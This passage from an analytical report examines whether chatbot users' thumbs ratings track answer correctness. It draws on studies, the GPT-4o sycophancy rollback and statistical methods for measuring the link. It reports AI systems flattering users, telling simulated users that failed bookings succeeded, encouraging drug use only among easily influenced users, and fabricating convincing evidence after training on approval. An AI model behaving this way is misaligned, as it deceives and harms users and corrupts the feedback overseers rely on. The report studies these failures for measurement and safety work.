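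The effect of the error's severity is the clearest, because Nahar and colleagues varied severity while keeping the questions the same. Without a warning, participants rated 48% of the badly false answers inaccurate, but only 25% of the slightly false ones. They spent less than a minute on each answer, which was evidently long enough to doubt that Napoleon was over seven feet tall. A height that was wrong by two and a half inches was much harder to recognize, and few people would have had a reason to look it up.

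Severity here means how far an answer is from the truth, not how much harm it could do. A patient may not notice that a chatbot has given double the correct dose of a medicine, which could be harmful, but most users would notice a harmless claim that Napoleon was seven feet tall. If developers fix the obvious mistakes first, the remaining ones will be those that users are least likely to notice. Ratings could then become a worse guide to correctness even as the chatbot becomes more accurate.

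## What deployed systems and models trained on ratings show

Outside of experiments, Anthropic has studied real users' thumbs ratings on a large scale, but without gold labels. Two other assistants' teams have published both satisfaction and accuracy figures. OpenAI, Meta and academic researchers have also trained models on real or simulated user feedback. Such training can weaken the link between ratings and correctness, even if it was strong at first.

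### Ratings of conversations with Claude

In *Who's in Charge?*, Sharma and colleagues analysed more than 500,000 interactions that users of Anthropic's chatbot Claude had rated between late 2024 and late 2025. They asked whether users approve of conversations that could give them false beliefs, or in which they leave moral judgments or important decisions to the chatbot.

Claude Haiku 4.5 first removed irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones. Claude Opus 4.5 then graded the rest for distorted beliefs, value judgments and actions, rating each as none, mild, moderate or severe. For beliefs, a conversation was moderate if, for example, Claude validated a questionable belief, and severe if it confirmed a delusion or made up information. In moderate and severe cases, Opus also looked for signs that the harm had already happened, such as a user regretting a message that Claude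 had written for them.

For each group, the researchers compared the share of ratings that were thumbs up with the baseline, which was the share for all rated interactions. Moderate and severe conversations were above the baseline on all three scales, and this pattern held across subject areas. Conversations in which users seemed to have adopted a false belief were also above the baseline, but those in which users seemed to have acted against their own values, or made a judgment at odds with them, were well below it.

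This may be because people who regret a decision know they have a reason to complain, while people who believe something false don't. But the labels may also account for some of the contrast. Opus counted remarks such as "I should have listened to my own intuition" as signs of a harmful action and remarks such as "you've opened my eyes" as signs of a false belief, so it was partly selecting unhappy users in the first case and happy users in the second.

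The labels may also be less accurate than they seem. Opus's grades were within one level of a human's more than 95% of the time, but there are only four levels. A classifier that graded every conversation "mild" would be within one level on all but the severe ones. The comparison with the baseline depends on separating mild from moderate, which agreement within one level does not measure.

Nobody checked whether each answer was true. In a separate sample of Claude conversations, outright fabrication was rare. Claude most often distorted users' beliefs by agreeing with what they already thought, frequently about another person's state of mind. Many such claims can't be definitively labelled true or false. Plain mistakes, such as naming the wrong capital, may not have been flagged, and would then have counted only towards the baseline.

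The ratings also apply to whole conversations and come only from people who chose to click. Users who feel vindicated may be especially likely to click. The study is good evidence that real users often approve of sycophancy, but it doesn't compare approval of correct and incorrect answers.

### Assistants that report both satisfaction and accuracy

GOV.UK Chat answers questions about British government services, using guidance from the government's website. It has been available in the GOV.UK app since March 2026, according to Government Digital Service's *GOV.UK Chat launches* (2026). Government Digital Service's *5 things we learned testing GOV.UK Chat* (2026) describes a survey in which 73% of app users found it useful and 64% were satisfied. Experts and automated tools rated 90% of its answers accurate.

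These figures are separate averages. The survey had only 45 responses, so the 64% has a margin of error of about 14 points, and it asked about the service as a whole. Even with a precise satisfaction figure for individual answers, the two averages could not show whether people were more satisfied with accurate ones. Suppose users were satisfied with 640 of 1,000 answers, and 900 of the 1,000 were accurate. All of these results would be possible:

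| | Satisfied with accurate answers | Satisfied with inaccurate answers | Difference |
|---|---|---|---|
| Every inaccurate answer disappoints | 640 of 900 (71%) | 0 of 100 (0%) | 71 points |
| Accuracy makes no difference | 576 of 900 (64%) | 64 of 100 (64%) | 0 points |
| Every inaccurate answer satisfies | 540 of 900 (60%) | 100 of 100 (100%) | −40 points |

The Government Digital Service has collected both user feedback and expert assessments from the start. Its *The findings of our first generative AI experiment* (2024) describes user surveys and expert checks of accuracy and completeness. Experts still analyse conversation logs, according to its *Developing GOV.UK Chat* (2026), so pairing ratings with expert checks would mainly require asking users to rate the answers that experts check. In the app study, reviewers assessed answers to 1,338 questions. If 10% of the answers were inaccurate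 and users had rated all of them, the difference in approval between accurate and inaccurate answers would have had a margin of error of about 9 points, small enough to detect a strong link.

*CodeAid* (2024) comes closer to pairing ratings with correctness. It describes an assistant that 372 students used during a 12-week programming course. Researchers checked 1,749 randomly chosen responses and found 79% correct, counting even minor inaccuracies as errors. Students rated how useful responses were from 1 to 5. The results give both measures for each of the assistant's five features:

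| Feature | Correct | Average rating | Rating before / after an update |
|---|---|---|---|
| Explain code | 95% | 4.17 | 4.19 / 4.16 |
| Help write code | 92% | 3.29 | 3.38 / 3.25 |
| General question | 91% | 4.04 | 3.99 / 4.10 |
| Question from code | 66% | 3.28 | 3.28 / 3.27 |
| Help fix code | 63% | 2.67 | 2.88 / 2.38 |

Across the five features in the table, average correctness and average rating have a correlation of about 0.8. This could happen even if students rated correct and incorrect answers the same within each feature. Fixing broken code is harder than explaining working code, which could lower correctness, and students whose programs don't run may be in a worse mood, which could lower their ratings.

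Halfway through the course, the developers switched to a newer model and redesigned several features. Correctness rose from 74% to 87%, yet ratings fell for four of the five features, in most cases only slightly. Part of the rise in correctness came from a change in how students used the assistant, so the lower ratings don't necessarily mean that students failed to notice better answers. "Help fix code", the least accurate feature, fell from 27% of uses to 13%. This and other shifts in use would have raised overall correctness by about 6 points, roughly half the actual increase, even if each feature's accuracy had stayed the same. Students also faced more complex assignments at the end of the course.

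The students' comments are more informative than the averages. Some students said they rated an answer highly because it was correct, and some said they gave a low rating because the information was incorrect or misleading. So at least some ratings reflected correctness, though comments can't show how many errors went unnoticed. Both models are also long out of date, as the newer one is GPT-3.5.

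Neither team reports ratings separately for correct and incorrect answers. Amazon's researchers did link thumbs ratings to scores for the same answers, but the scores came from language models, not experts.

### What training on ratings rewards

Training on ratings can raise approval without improving accuracy. In the running example of 900 answers, users approved of 90% of long correct answers and 85% of long incorrect ones. If training made every answer long without changing which ones were correct, overall approval would rise from 79% to 89%, while accuracy stayed at 80%. The length-adjusted difference in approval between correct and incorrect answers would fall from 14 points to 5.

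Sharma, Tong and colleagues (2024), in *Towards Understanding Sycophancy in Language Models*, found early evidence that people favour responses that agree with the user. They used GPT-4 to describe 15,000 pairs of responses by 23 features, then tested which features predicted which response people preferred. Matching the user's beliefs was one of the strongest predictors. They also generated several answers to the same question and kept the one that Claude 2's reward model scored highest. These answers were less truthful than those chosen by the same reward model when it was prompted to favour truthful answers.

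The people in that data set compared pairs of responses, and the models date from 2023. A year after the study appeared, OpenAI had a similar problem with thumbs ratings themselves. On 24 April 2025, it began releasing an update to GPT-4o, then a widely used model in ChatGPT. The update flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI began withdrawing it four days later.

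According to OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025), the update added a reward signal based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down data. OpenAI still considered the signal useful, since "a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong". But it believed that adding this signal, combined with other changes, had weakened its main reward signal, which had been limiting sycophancy.

OpenAI's tests failed to stop the release. A small number of users tried the new version and seemed to like it, but thumbs ratings are one of the measures used in such trials. If training has taught a model to earn approval by flattery, the flattery will raise its score on a test based on approval. Some expert testers had felt that the model's behaviour was slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for sycophancy and went ahead because users had responded well.

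OpenAI did not publish the model's accuracy before and after the update, and it had also changed how the model used memory and newer data. The episode therefore can't show how much the thumbs signal contributed, or whether false answers became more common. OpenAI promised to add tests for sycophancy and to block releases over problems such as hallucination even when user trials looked good. In an earlier statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, it also said it would give more weight to long-term satisfaction. That could help only with errors that users later discover.

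Meta published a more controlled test, *Reinforcement Learning from User Feedback* (Han, Chen and colleagues, 2025). The researchers trained a reward model to predict when users of Meta's chatbot would give an answer a heart, called a "Love" reaction. Users did this for only about 0.1% of messages, often to end a conversation warmly.

The researchers then trained three versions of a chatbot, giving the predicted hearts no weight, a small weight or a larger one alongside rewards for helpfulness and safety. They randomly assigned users to a version and collected at least a million prompts for each:

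| Weight on hearts | Change in heart reactions | Helpfulness score | Answers containing "bye" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | – | 1.53 | 0.7% |
| 0.1 | +10% | 1.46 | 2.0% |
| 0.3 | +28% | 1.28 | 2.8% |

The answers became more cheerful but hardly changed in length. The version with the largest weight sometimes said goodbye repeatedly to users who had not asked to end the conversation, because messages containing "bye" were twice as likely as average to receive a heart.

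Across ten earlier versions of the chatbot, the reward model's average score had a correlation of 0.95 with the change in heart reactions. But Han and colleagues found that the model "appears to be poor at discriminating factual vs. non-factual responses", and concluded that it was probably useful only for improving tone or style.

The researchers gave no figures for how poorly the reward model recognized factual answers and did not report the three chatbots' accuracy. Users gave hearts to some factual answers they perceived as correct, but a heart is more emotional than a thumbs up, so thumbs ratings on factual questions might have taught a reward model more about truth.

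Training on human preferences does not always encourage agreement as strongly as users' own ratings would. In the Claude feedback study, Sharma and colleagues also tested a recent reward model that Anthropic had trained to favour helpful, honest and harmless answers. They wrote 360 prompts designed to draw out answers that would distort users' beliefs, judgments or actions, generated 32 answers to each, and selected those the reward model scored highest. Users appeared to prefer the harmful answers, but selecting by the reward model's scores neither raised nor lowered their share much. The researchers warn that the model they used to identify harmful answers was inconsistent.

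### Errors that become harder to notice

Training on ratings discourages the errors that users notice and dislike, but it may encourage those that they miss.

Williams, Carroll and colleagues used a simulation to show how this can happen in *On Targeted Manipulation and Deception when Optimizing LLMs for User Feedback* (2024). They repeatedly trained a small model, Llama-3-8B-Instruct, on thumbs ratings from users simulated by other language models. In one scenario, the user asked the chatbot to book something such as a flight, but the booking tool returned an error that the user could not see.

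Simulated users tended to respond badly when the chatbot admitted that a booking had failed. After several rounds of training, it often told them that the booking had succeeded, or tried to talk them out of the trip. A real traveller would eventually discover the missing booking, but only after their thumbs up had become training data.

In another scenario, only some users were easily influenced and gave good ratings when the chatbot encouraged harmful behaviour, such as drug use. Even when they were only 2% of users, the chatbot learned to recognize them and encouraged harmful behaviour only with them. A random sample of 1,000 conversations would include about 20 of theirs, too few to noticeably affect the overall result. Researchers therefore need larger samples from people who might be vulnerable, such as those asking for emotional support.

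Adding safety training did little to prevent the harmful behaviour. Using a language model to filter out bad conversations helped somewhat more, but sometimes led to subtler manipulation. The trained models often scored no worse than the original on standard tests for sycophancy and toxicity.

Williams and colleagues designed the scenarios so that harmful answers would earn better ratings. They acknowledge that the simulated feedback is not always realistic. The study shows what training on ratings can do when users reward harmful answers, but it doesn't measure how often real users do so.

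In *Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF*, Wen, Zhong and colleagues (2024) tested how well real people judge a model's answers. RLHF, or reinforcement learning from human feedback, is the usual way of training a model on human judgments with a reward model. The researchers trained small models to answer questions about long passages, using two different reward models. They also trained small models to write programs, using a simple automatic test in place of human checks. Before and after training, 35 people judged answers to the questions, with three minutes for each, and ten students judged the programs, with ten minutes for each. The researchers knew which answers were correct, but the participants had to rely on their own judgment.

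| Task | Change in approval | Wrong judgments: before / after | Incorrect answers accepted: before / after |
|---|---|---|---|
| Questions, general reward model | +9.4 points | 40.8% / 48.2% | 46.7% / 70.2% |
| Questions, task-specific reward model | +6.0 points | 42.9% / 58.5% | 41.0% / 65.1% |
| Programming | +14.3 points | 31.3% / 45.7% | 29.6% / 47.9% |

The models' correctness barely improved in any of the three tests, but people approved of their answers more often and misjudged them more often. The trained models gave more consistent arguments for wrong answers and made up more convincing evidence. Their faulty programs were harder to read and often passed the few simple tests the students wrote.

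Each question had only two options, so people ended up doing worse than chance with the task-specific reward model. If half the model's answers were correct both before and after training, these error rates mean that people approved of correct answers about 14 percentage points more often than incorrect ones before training, and of incorrect answers about 17 points more often than correct ones afterward.

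Later work casts doubt on how far these results apply to ordinary training. In *Is the evidence in 'Language Models Learn to Mislead Humans via RLHF' valid?* (ICLR Blogposts), Aaryan Chandna, Lukas Fluri and Micah Carroll examined the original code. They found that the training code cut the passages so short that about 86–88% no longer contained enough information to answer the question. The reward models received the question and the argument but not the passage, so they could not check the answer. The model being trained usually could not work out the right answer, but it could get a higher reward by sounding convincing.

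The three reran the test with the general reward model, but gave both models the full passage. They also used a newer model and asked it to reason step by step. Accuracy rose from 49% to 72% during training, whereas in the original setup it had stayed at about 50%. They did not rerun the other two tests or repeat the human evaluation, so nobody knows whether people would have judged the corrected model's answers more accurately. The three accept that training on human feedback creates an incentive to mislead. Carroll had also worked on the study with simulated users.

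Wen and colleagues stand by their conclusion in a reply published with *Do language models really learn to mislead humans via RLHF?*. They argue that training software commonly cuts long texts, and that they withheld the passage from the reward model because people with limited time can't check long documents either.

The second argument applies well to thumbs ratings, because a user who asks a chatbot about a report they haven't read is in much the same position as a reward model without access to the passage. But it doesn't justify hiding most of the passage from the answering model. Together, the original study and the rerun suggest that training on approval is most likely to reward persuasion when neither the model nor the person judging it has the information needed to answer correctly. Both can help improve accuracy when they have that information.

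### Measuring again after each round of training

A strong link between ratings and correctness may not hold after the next update. A company that finds one should repeat the measurement after each round of training, with newly sampled answers and new gold labels, since the old labels apply only to the old version's answers.

A company updating its model should run the old and new versions at the same time and randomly assign users to them. Otherwise, changes in what people ask can look like changes in the model, as they partly did with *CodeAid*. The company should report each version's accuracy and the difference in approval between its correct and incorrect answers, because an update could improve one and worsen the other.

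As with the comparison of two writing styles, detecting a 10-point change in the difference in approval between correct and incorrect answers takes about 2,300 ratings, or 580 correct and 580 incorrect answers from each version. If the new version is right 95% of the time, it takes a random sample of about 11,600 of its answers to find 580 errors. Using an LLM judge to flag suspected errors can reduce the work.

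Between full measurements, the company can do a rough check with figures it already has. In the running example, users approve of 80% of correct answers, so if they kept rating the same way, approval could not rise above 80% even if the chatbot never made another mistake. An increase from 79% to 89% after an update would therefore need another cause, such as longer answers, a warmer tone or a change in who gives ratings.

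The company should also keep the gold labels for this test out of training, or the test will have the same weakness as OpenAI's user trial.

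## How to read a near-zero or negative result

When users approve of correct and incorrect answers about equally often, their ratings may be unrelated to correctness. But a small sample, mislabeled answers or a preference for long answers can produce the same result even if users respond to errors. A negative difference, where users approve of incorrect answers more often, also has several possible causes.

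### Six checks before concluding that there is no link

Researchers can work through these checks in order. The early ones need only the data they already have, while the last requires new ratings.

1. Check the width of the confidence interval. An interval that contains both zero and a difference large enough to matter, such as −2 to 12 points, leaves the question open. Researchers should say so, and calculate how many more answers they need.

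2. Count the incorrect answers. A chatbot that is right 98% of the time gives only 20 incorrect answers per 1,000. If users approved of 80% of its correct answers and 75% of its incorrect ones, the margin of error would be about 19 points, and a single click would move the approval rate for incorrect answers by 5 points. Researchers can find more errors by having an LLM judge flag suspicious answers and then weighting the results.

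3. Check the labels. Warning signs include a low kappa and mistakes on hidden test items. Suppose 5% of the labels for those 1,000 answers are wrong. The checkers would label 68 answers incorrect, but 49 of them would really be correct. Another checker can repair most of the damage by reviewing just those 68 answers, because the group labelled correct contains only about one missed error. Mixing in some answers labelled correct keeps the reviewer from expecting every answer to be wrong.

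4. Look for refusals or a style that hides the link. If wrongful refusals count as correct, the 5-point difference in the running example becomes −2. Style may be hiding a link if approval varies a lot with length or tone and most errors occur in the style that users like. Researchers should set refusals aside and compare answers of similar length, unless length is part of what makes an answer correct.

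5. Look for groups of users who rate differently. Suppose a quarter of the 900 ratings came from people who knew the subject. They approved of 80% of correct answers and 60% of incorrect ones, while everyone else approved of 80% of both. Together they would produce exactly the 80% and 75% in the running example. Researchers should define such groups before seeing the ratings, preferably with a short test of knowledge, because a search through 20 arbitrary groups will usually turn up at least one "significant" difference by chance. They also need enough errors in each group. The knowledgeable users here would have seen only 45, so their 20-point difference would have a margin of error of about 15 points.

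6. Check who chose to rate. Researchers can label a random sample of unrated answers and compare how often users rated correct and incorrect ones. In the earlier example where clicking habits turned a 20-point difference into −6, users rated 1.4% of correct answers and 1.0% of incorrect ones. Equal rates would not rule out selection bias, because extra clicks from satisfied users can offset missing clicks from dissatisfied ones. The remedy is to ask for ratings on a random sample.

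### Including errors that users should catch

Laboratories often run a positive control, a sample that should give a positive result if the test works. In a study of ratings, the control is a set of answers with errors so obvious that almost everyone should notice them. When Nahar and colleagues showed people badly false answers, such as that Napoleon was over seven feet tall, the difference in approval was about 45 points.

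If users approve of blatant errors as often as correct answers, researchers should suspect the test before they draw conclusions about the users. Participants may be clicking without reading, or the software may be attaching ratings to the wrong answers. Someone may also have swapped the codes for thumbs up and thumbs down, which would make users appear to approve of most blatant errors. Including blatant errors as a control is therefore just as useful when the main result is negative.

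A positive control needs few ratings because the expected effect is large. About 25 ratings of correct answers and 25 of obviously wrong ones are enough to detect a difference between 80% and 40% approval. A company should not give false answers to people who rely on its product, so it should recruit participants, use harmless topics and correct the errors afterwards. Alternatively, reviewers who can't see the ratings can mark the chatbot's obvious mistakes in ordinary logs. For example, calculating a 15% tip on $80 as $15 would count, because users can easily check the arithmetic.

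If users give blatant errors a thumbs down but ordinary errors a thumbs up, the rating system works, and users either miss the ordinary errors or don't mind them. Adding errors of intermediate difficulty would show roughly where users stop noticing. The result for ordinary errors still needs its own confidence interval, because a clear result on blatant errors does not make up for a small sample of ordinary ones.

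### Three conclusions that are easy to confuse

A headline such as "Ratings barely track correctness" could describe any of these results:

| Study | Difference in approval (95% interval) | Difference at equal length | Conclusion |
|---|---|---|---|
| The 900 answers, if nobody had recorded their length | 5 points (−2 to 12) | Unknown | The study can't tell whether ratings track correctness |
| 9,000 answers with the same percentages | 5 points (3 to 7) | 14 points (11 to 17) | Users respond to errors, but raw ratings are a poor guide to correctness |
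| A random sample of 6,000 answers, with 80% approval of both correct and incorrect ones | 0 points (−2.5 to 2.5) | About 0 points | Any link between ratings and correctness is too small to matter |

Researchers with only the 900 ratings and labels would have learned very little. With ten times as many answers, they would know that the raw difference is small. If the company had decided in advance that differences below 10 points had no practical use, an equivalence test would confirm that this one was below that limit. Users would still be responding to errors, since they prefer correct answers by 14 points when length is equal. The company could not use its approval rate to measure accuracy, but it might learn something from ratings by comparing answers of similar length.

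The 6,000 answers support a much stronger conclusion because they include 1,200 incorrect ones and the interval lies well within a margin of 5 points. The conclusion also depends on the zero result among answers of equal length, since a preference for long answers could otherwise have cancelled out a preference for correct ones. If the labels are reliable, nearly everyone asked gave a rating, and users rejected the blatant errors, researchers can conclude that ratings of this chatbot are unrelated to correctness within that margin. A chatbot that made more obvious mistakes could give a different result.

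The running example falls between the first two rows. Its researchers recorded length, so they have evidence that users respond to errors, but they don't know whether the raw difference is large enough to be useful.

### Explaining a negative difference

Incorrect answers can get more approval than correct ones for at least four reasons, and each has its own test:

| Explanation | Test | Result that supports it |
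|---|---|---|
| Selection: people who dislike correct answers are especially likely to click | Request ratings on a random sample | The negative difference disappears |
| Harder questions: the chatbot makes more mistakes on questions whose askers are generous | Compare correct and incorrect answers to the same question | The negative difference disappears |
| True answers disappoint or correct the user | Compare answers that are equally welcome | The negative difference disappears |
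| Errors please: the false content is more attractive than the truth | Randomly show people a true or false version that is otherwise alike | The false version gets more approval |

Researchers should test for selection first, because unrepresentative ratings can distort the other comparisons.

Question difficulty can produce a negative difference even if no user prefers wrong answers. Suppose a chatbot receives equal numbers of hard and easy questions, and gets 60% of the hard ones and 95% of the easy ones right. Users approve of 85% of answers to hard questions, because they are grateful for any detailed reply, and 75% of answers to easy ones, whether or not the answers are correct. The difference would be zero among answers to the same question, but overall approval would be 79% for correct answers and 84% for incorrect ones, because most of the errors are in answers to hard questions.

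The result can also be negative because correct answers contain bad news more often than incorrect ones. Suppose 95% of a chatbot's incorrect answers give users welcome news, compared with 60% of its correct ones. When the news is welcome, users approve of 90% of correct answers and 85% of incorrect ones. When it is unwelcome, they approve of 50% and 45%. Approval is 5 points higher for correct answers in both cases, yet overall it is 74% for correct answers and 83% for incorrect ones.

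To test whether unwelcome news explains the result, coders should judge from the question alone what the user was hoping for, and count an answer that corrects a user's false belief as unwelcome. If users still prefer incorrect answers among those that are equally welcome, the errors themselves may be attractive. An invented reference can seem more authoritative than an honest general statement, and a made-up anecdote can be more entertaining than the facts. An experiment with planted errors can confirm this, as long as the true and false versions are equally welcome.

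Several of these explanations can be true at once, so researchers should report how much of the negative difference remains after each test. The original figure is still correct after the cause is found. A company that trained its chatbot on the ratings in the bad-news example would still reward false reassurance, even though its users slightly prefer the truth.

### What a near-zero result does not show

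A near-zero result can occur even when users care a great deal about the truth, because they may be unable to recognize errors, as Łajewska and colleagues' results suggest. Asking users to rate the answers again once they know the truth can distinguish indifference from an inability to recognize errors.

A near-zero or negative result also doesn't show that written complaints are uninformative. In the running example, 45 of the 189 thumbs down (24%) went to incorrect answers. Suppose users explained 25 of the 189 by naming a factual error, and 20 of those 25 answers (80%) were incorrect. The complaints would then be a useful sign of error, although the thumbs alone were almost uninformative about correctness. Don-Yehiya and colleagues found that models fixed more errors when they received feedback, which also suggests that the content of a complaint can be valuable.

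Finally, ratings that can't separate one chatbot's correct answers from its incorrect ones may still help to rank different models.

### Telling answers apart and ranking models

An answer-level correlation measures whether a chatbot's correct answers get better ratings than its incorrect ones. A model-level correlation measures whether more accurate models get better average ratings. The two can be completely different:

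| Model | Accuracy | Approval of correct answers | Approval of incorrect answers | Overall approval |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 60% | 70% | 70% | 70% |
| B | 75% | 75% | 75% | 75% |
| C | 90% | 80% | 80% | 80% |

Overall approval ranks these models in order of accuracy, with a correlation of 1. But for any one model, a correct answer is no more likely to get a thumbs up than a wrong one. This could happen if the developers who make their models more accurate also make them write better, and users notice only the writing. Researchers who pooled equal numbers of answers from all three models would find approval about 3 points higher for correct answers, entirely because of differences between models. They should therefore calculate the link between ratings and correctness separately for each model.

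A weak answer-level link can also be enough to rank models if there are many ratings. If users approved of 80% of correct answers and 75% of incorrect ones from every model, a model with 60% accuracy would have 78% approval and one with 95% accuracy would have 79.75%. Detecting that gap would take about 8,500 ratings per model. A small difference in style between the models could easily reverse the ranking, since users in the running example approved of long answers far more often than short ones.

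The best evidence on real models comes from comparing Chatbot Arena's rankings with benchmarks, standard tests that usually have known answers. In *Project MPG* (2024), Arena scores had a rank correlation of 0.85 with MMLU, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. *Auto-Arena* (2024) reported correlations of 0.56 for MMLU, 0.37 for GPQA (graduate-level science questions) and −0.15 for the OpenLLM benchmark. But *Auto-Arena* compared only nine models, so the 95% interval for its MMLU correlation runs from roughly −0.2 to 0.9, which makes the two MMLU results compatible.

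Maimon, Cohen and colleagues (2025), in *From Benchmarks to Skills*, compared Arena rankings with 44 benchmarks for 13 models. Models' average benchmark scores had a rank correlation of about 0.86 with their Arena rankings. For one benchmark, whose questions require facts from several Wikipedia articles, the correlation was 0.97. That figure probably overstates the link, because the researchers singled it out as the highest of 44.

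The researchers also identified eight underlying skills by grouping benchmarks on which the same models tended to do well. General language understanding and specialist knowledge were closely related to Arena rankings, while graduate-level reasoning and factual and numerical precision were only weakly related. They attribute this to voters preferring fluent, confident answers over qualities that take careful checking. This is plausible, but they did not test what voters noticed, and some benchmarks within the weakly related skills correlated strongly with the rankings. A language model graded the benchmarks that required written answers, so not all scores are independent measures of correctness.

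*Correlating and Predicting Human Evaluations of Language Models from Natural Language Processing* (Schaeffer, Koura and colleagues, 2025) used paid annotators instead of website visitors. More than 2,000 people made over 13,000 comparisons between answers from four versions of Meta's Llama 2 and answers from GPT-3.5. Most of the 160 benchmark scores correlated strongly and positively with people's preferences. Preferences on prompts designed to provoke dishonest or harmful answers correlated negatively with most benchmarks, and preferences on open-ended questions were almost uncorrelated with them.

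Despite the large number of comparisons, each of these correlations was calculated from only four models. With four data points, two unrelated measures will have a correlation above 0.8 or below −0.8 about one time in five. The models also differed mainly in size, so any two measures that improve with size would appear related. The study is therefore weak evidence for both the positive and the negative correlations.

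People can also prefer models that are less sycophantic. *PersistBench* (2026) tested how chatbots use their memory of a user, and six annotators gave 150 ratings to answers from eight models. The models they preferred had much lower rates of sycophancy, with a correlation of −0.88 between preference and sycophancy. But these annotators were helping to validate a benchmark, so they may have looked for sycophancy more carefully than a flattered user would.

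The results suggest that average preferences can separate strong models from weak ones but are less reliable for models that are close together. Two models that Maimon and colleagues examined had Arena scores of 1322 and 1316 but quite different strengths. *Who Defines "Best"?* (2026) warns that rankings based on preferences favour perceived helpfulness and only weakly constrain factual correctness. Thumbs ratings may do worse than Arena votes, because each user sees one answer instead of two and different products attract different users.

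### Why a positive correlation would not be enough

Even if users clearly approve of correct answers more often than incorrect ones, the approval rate does not measure accuracy. In the running example, the chatbot is right 80% of the time and has 79% approval. Suppose another chatbot is right only 60% of the time, and its users approve of 85% of correct answers and 70% of incorrect ones. That 15-point gap is three times as large as the first chatbot's, but overall approval is also 79%. The second chatbot makes twice as many mistakes, and the company could not tell that from the approval rates.

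To convert approval into accuracy, a company has to know how often users approve of correct and incorrect answers, which it can learn only by checking answers. It also has to assume that those rates stay the same, although a new writing style, a different group of users or training on the ratings could change them. If users approved of a chatbot's correct answers 15 percentage points more often than its incorrect ones, and both rates rose by 5 points after an update, the chatbot would seem 33 percentage points more accurate even if its accuracy had not changed.

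A positive correlation could help a company decide which answers to check first, since those with a thumbs down would be more likely to contain errors. But the checkers would still have to establish which answers were wrong.

### The precedent of student ratings

Universities have faced the same problem for decades. Many use students' ratings of their teachers to decide whom to hire or promote, assuming that students learn more from highly rated teachers. Like chatbot users, students often know less about the subject than whoever they are rating.

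Researchers usually test the assumption in courses where several sections have different teachers but the same final exam. They correlate the sections' average ratings with their average exam scores, which resembles a model-level correlation with teachers in place of models. In 1981, Peter Cohen published a meta-analysis, a statistical combination of earlier studies, that reported an average correlation of 0.43. Later reviews and guides for teachers often cited it as proof that student ratings were valid.

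*Meta-analysis of faculty's teaching effectiveness* (Uttl, White and Gonzalez, 2017) found that small studies had inflated this figure. Many of the studies covered ten sections or fewer, and some reported correlations above 0.90. Correlations from such small samples are unstable. Two studies from 1953, each with five sections, found correlations of 0.89 and −0.80.

Random error would push some results up and others down, but journals are more likely to publish statistically significant results. A correlation has to reach about 0.88 to be significant in a study of five sections, but only 0.20 in a study of 100. Published small studies therefore tend to have very large correlations. When Uttl and colleagues plotted each study's correlation against its size, the larger studies had much smaller correlations. Restricting Cohen's data to studies with at least 30 sections reduced the average from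 0.43 to 0.27.

They then combined 97 studies, including newer ones:

| Studies included | Average correlation | After correcting for small-study effects |
|---|---|---|
| All 97 | 0.23 | 0.12 (0.03 to 0.21) |
| The 34 that adjusted for students' earlier knowledge or ability | 0.16 | −0.06 (−0.17 to 0.07) |

The adjustment for earlier ability matters because studies could rarely assign students to sections at random. If stronger students chose certain teachers and also gave them higher ratings, those teachers would seem to have taught them more. The correction estimates what an extremely large study would have found. Other corrections for the 34 studies gave results between −0.03 and 0.08, so the near-zero figure does not depend on one method.

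Uttl and colleagues conclude that students do not learn more from highly rated teachers. Their best-controlled results support the slightly weaker claim that any average link between ratings and learning is probably very small. The average could also hide differences between courses, because the studies' results varied more than chance would explain.

Defenders of student ratings argue that critical studies often use poor measures. Benton and Li (2019), in *Judging the Credibility of Quantitative Student Ratings of Instruction Research*, advise readers to ask whether the rating form and the exam were reliable, and whether the researchers ruled out other explanations. They work for the IDEA Center, which has its own student rating form, but their advice is sound because an unreliable exam weakens the correlation just as wrong gold labels do.

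However, poor measurement is unlikely to explain the whole result. If the ratings had a reliability of 0.8 and the exams 0.6, where 1 means no random error, a true correlation of 0.43 would appear as about 0.30 (0.43 × √(0.8 × 0.6)), still far above the upper limit of 0.07. A more serious objection is that exams measure only part of what students learn. Student ratings might reflect curiosity or confidence that a final exam doesn't measure, just as thumbs ratings might reflect helpfulness that a gold label doesn't capture.

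Benton and Li also describe a study that shows how a more specific question can help. Students in one course rated their progress on several learning objectives. Ratings for the objectives the course was meant to teach had positive correlations with four of five exams, while ratings for the other objectives had almost none. This pattern is harder to explain by general satisfaction, which should have raised both kinds of rating. Chatbot researchers could similarly test whether an "Is it accurate?" rating correlates with an answer's accuracy but not its tone.

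The debate over student evaluations of teaching has continued. Gilbert and Gilbert (2025) titled an observational study *Student evaluations of teaching do not reflect student learning*. The University of Toronto's *2025 Renewed Validation Study Final Report* (2025) treats the university's course surveys as a measure of the learning experiences students report, not of teaching effectiveness. A company could likewise call its approval rate "reported satisfaction" and measure accuracy separately.

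Small samples are a problem in chatbot research too. The Arena comparisons with 9 and 13 models have about as many data points as the small teaching studies, and the study of physics students had only nine cases of incorrect feedback in its main comparison. If journals and companies publish mainly striking results, the literature could exaggerate links in either direction. Anyone who combines these studies should plot each result against the number of incorrect answers or models it is based on, and look for unpublished results.

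### Reporting the result

A report on the running example should not claim that users can't recognize errors, or that ratings are a good measure of accuracy once length is taken into account. It could describe the result like this:

Users gave a thumbs up to 80% of 720 correct answers and 75% of 180 incorrect ones, a difference of 5 percentage points (95% interval: −2 to 12). This estimate is too imprecise to show whether the chatbot's raw ratings track correctness. Among answers of similar length, users approved of correct answers 14 points more often than incorrect ones (95% interval: 6 to 22), which suggests that they respond to at least some errors, although differences in question difficulty could explain part of the gap. The answers came from a random sample of 1,000 factual questions, and checkers labelled the answers without seeing the ratings. These figures leave out 100 wrongful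 refusals, 20 of which received a thumbs up. The findings apply to factual questions and to this version of the chatbot, and do not justify using its approval rate as a measure of accuracy.
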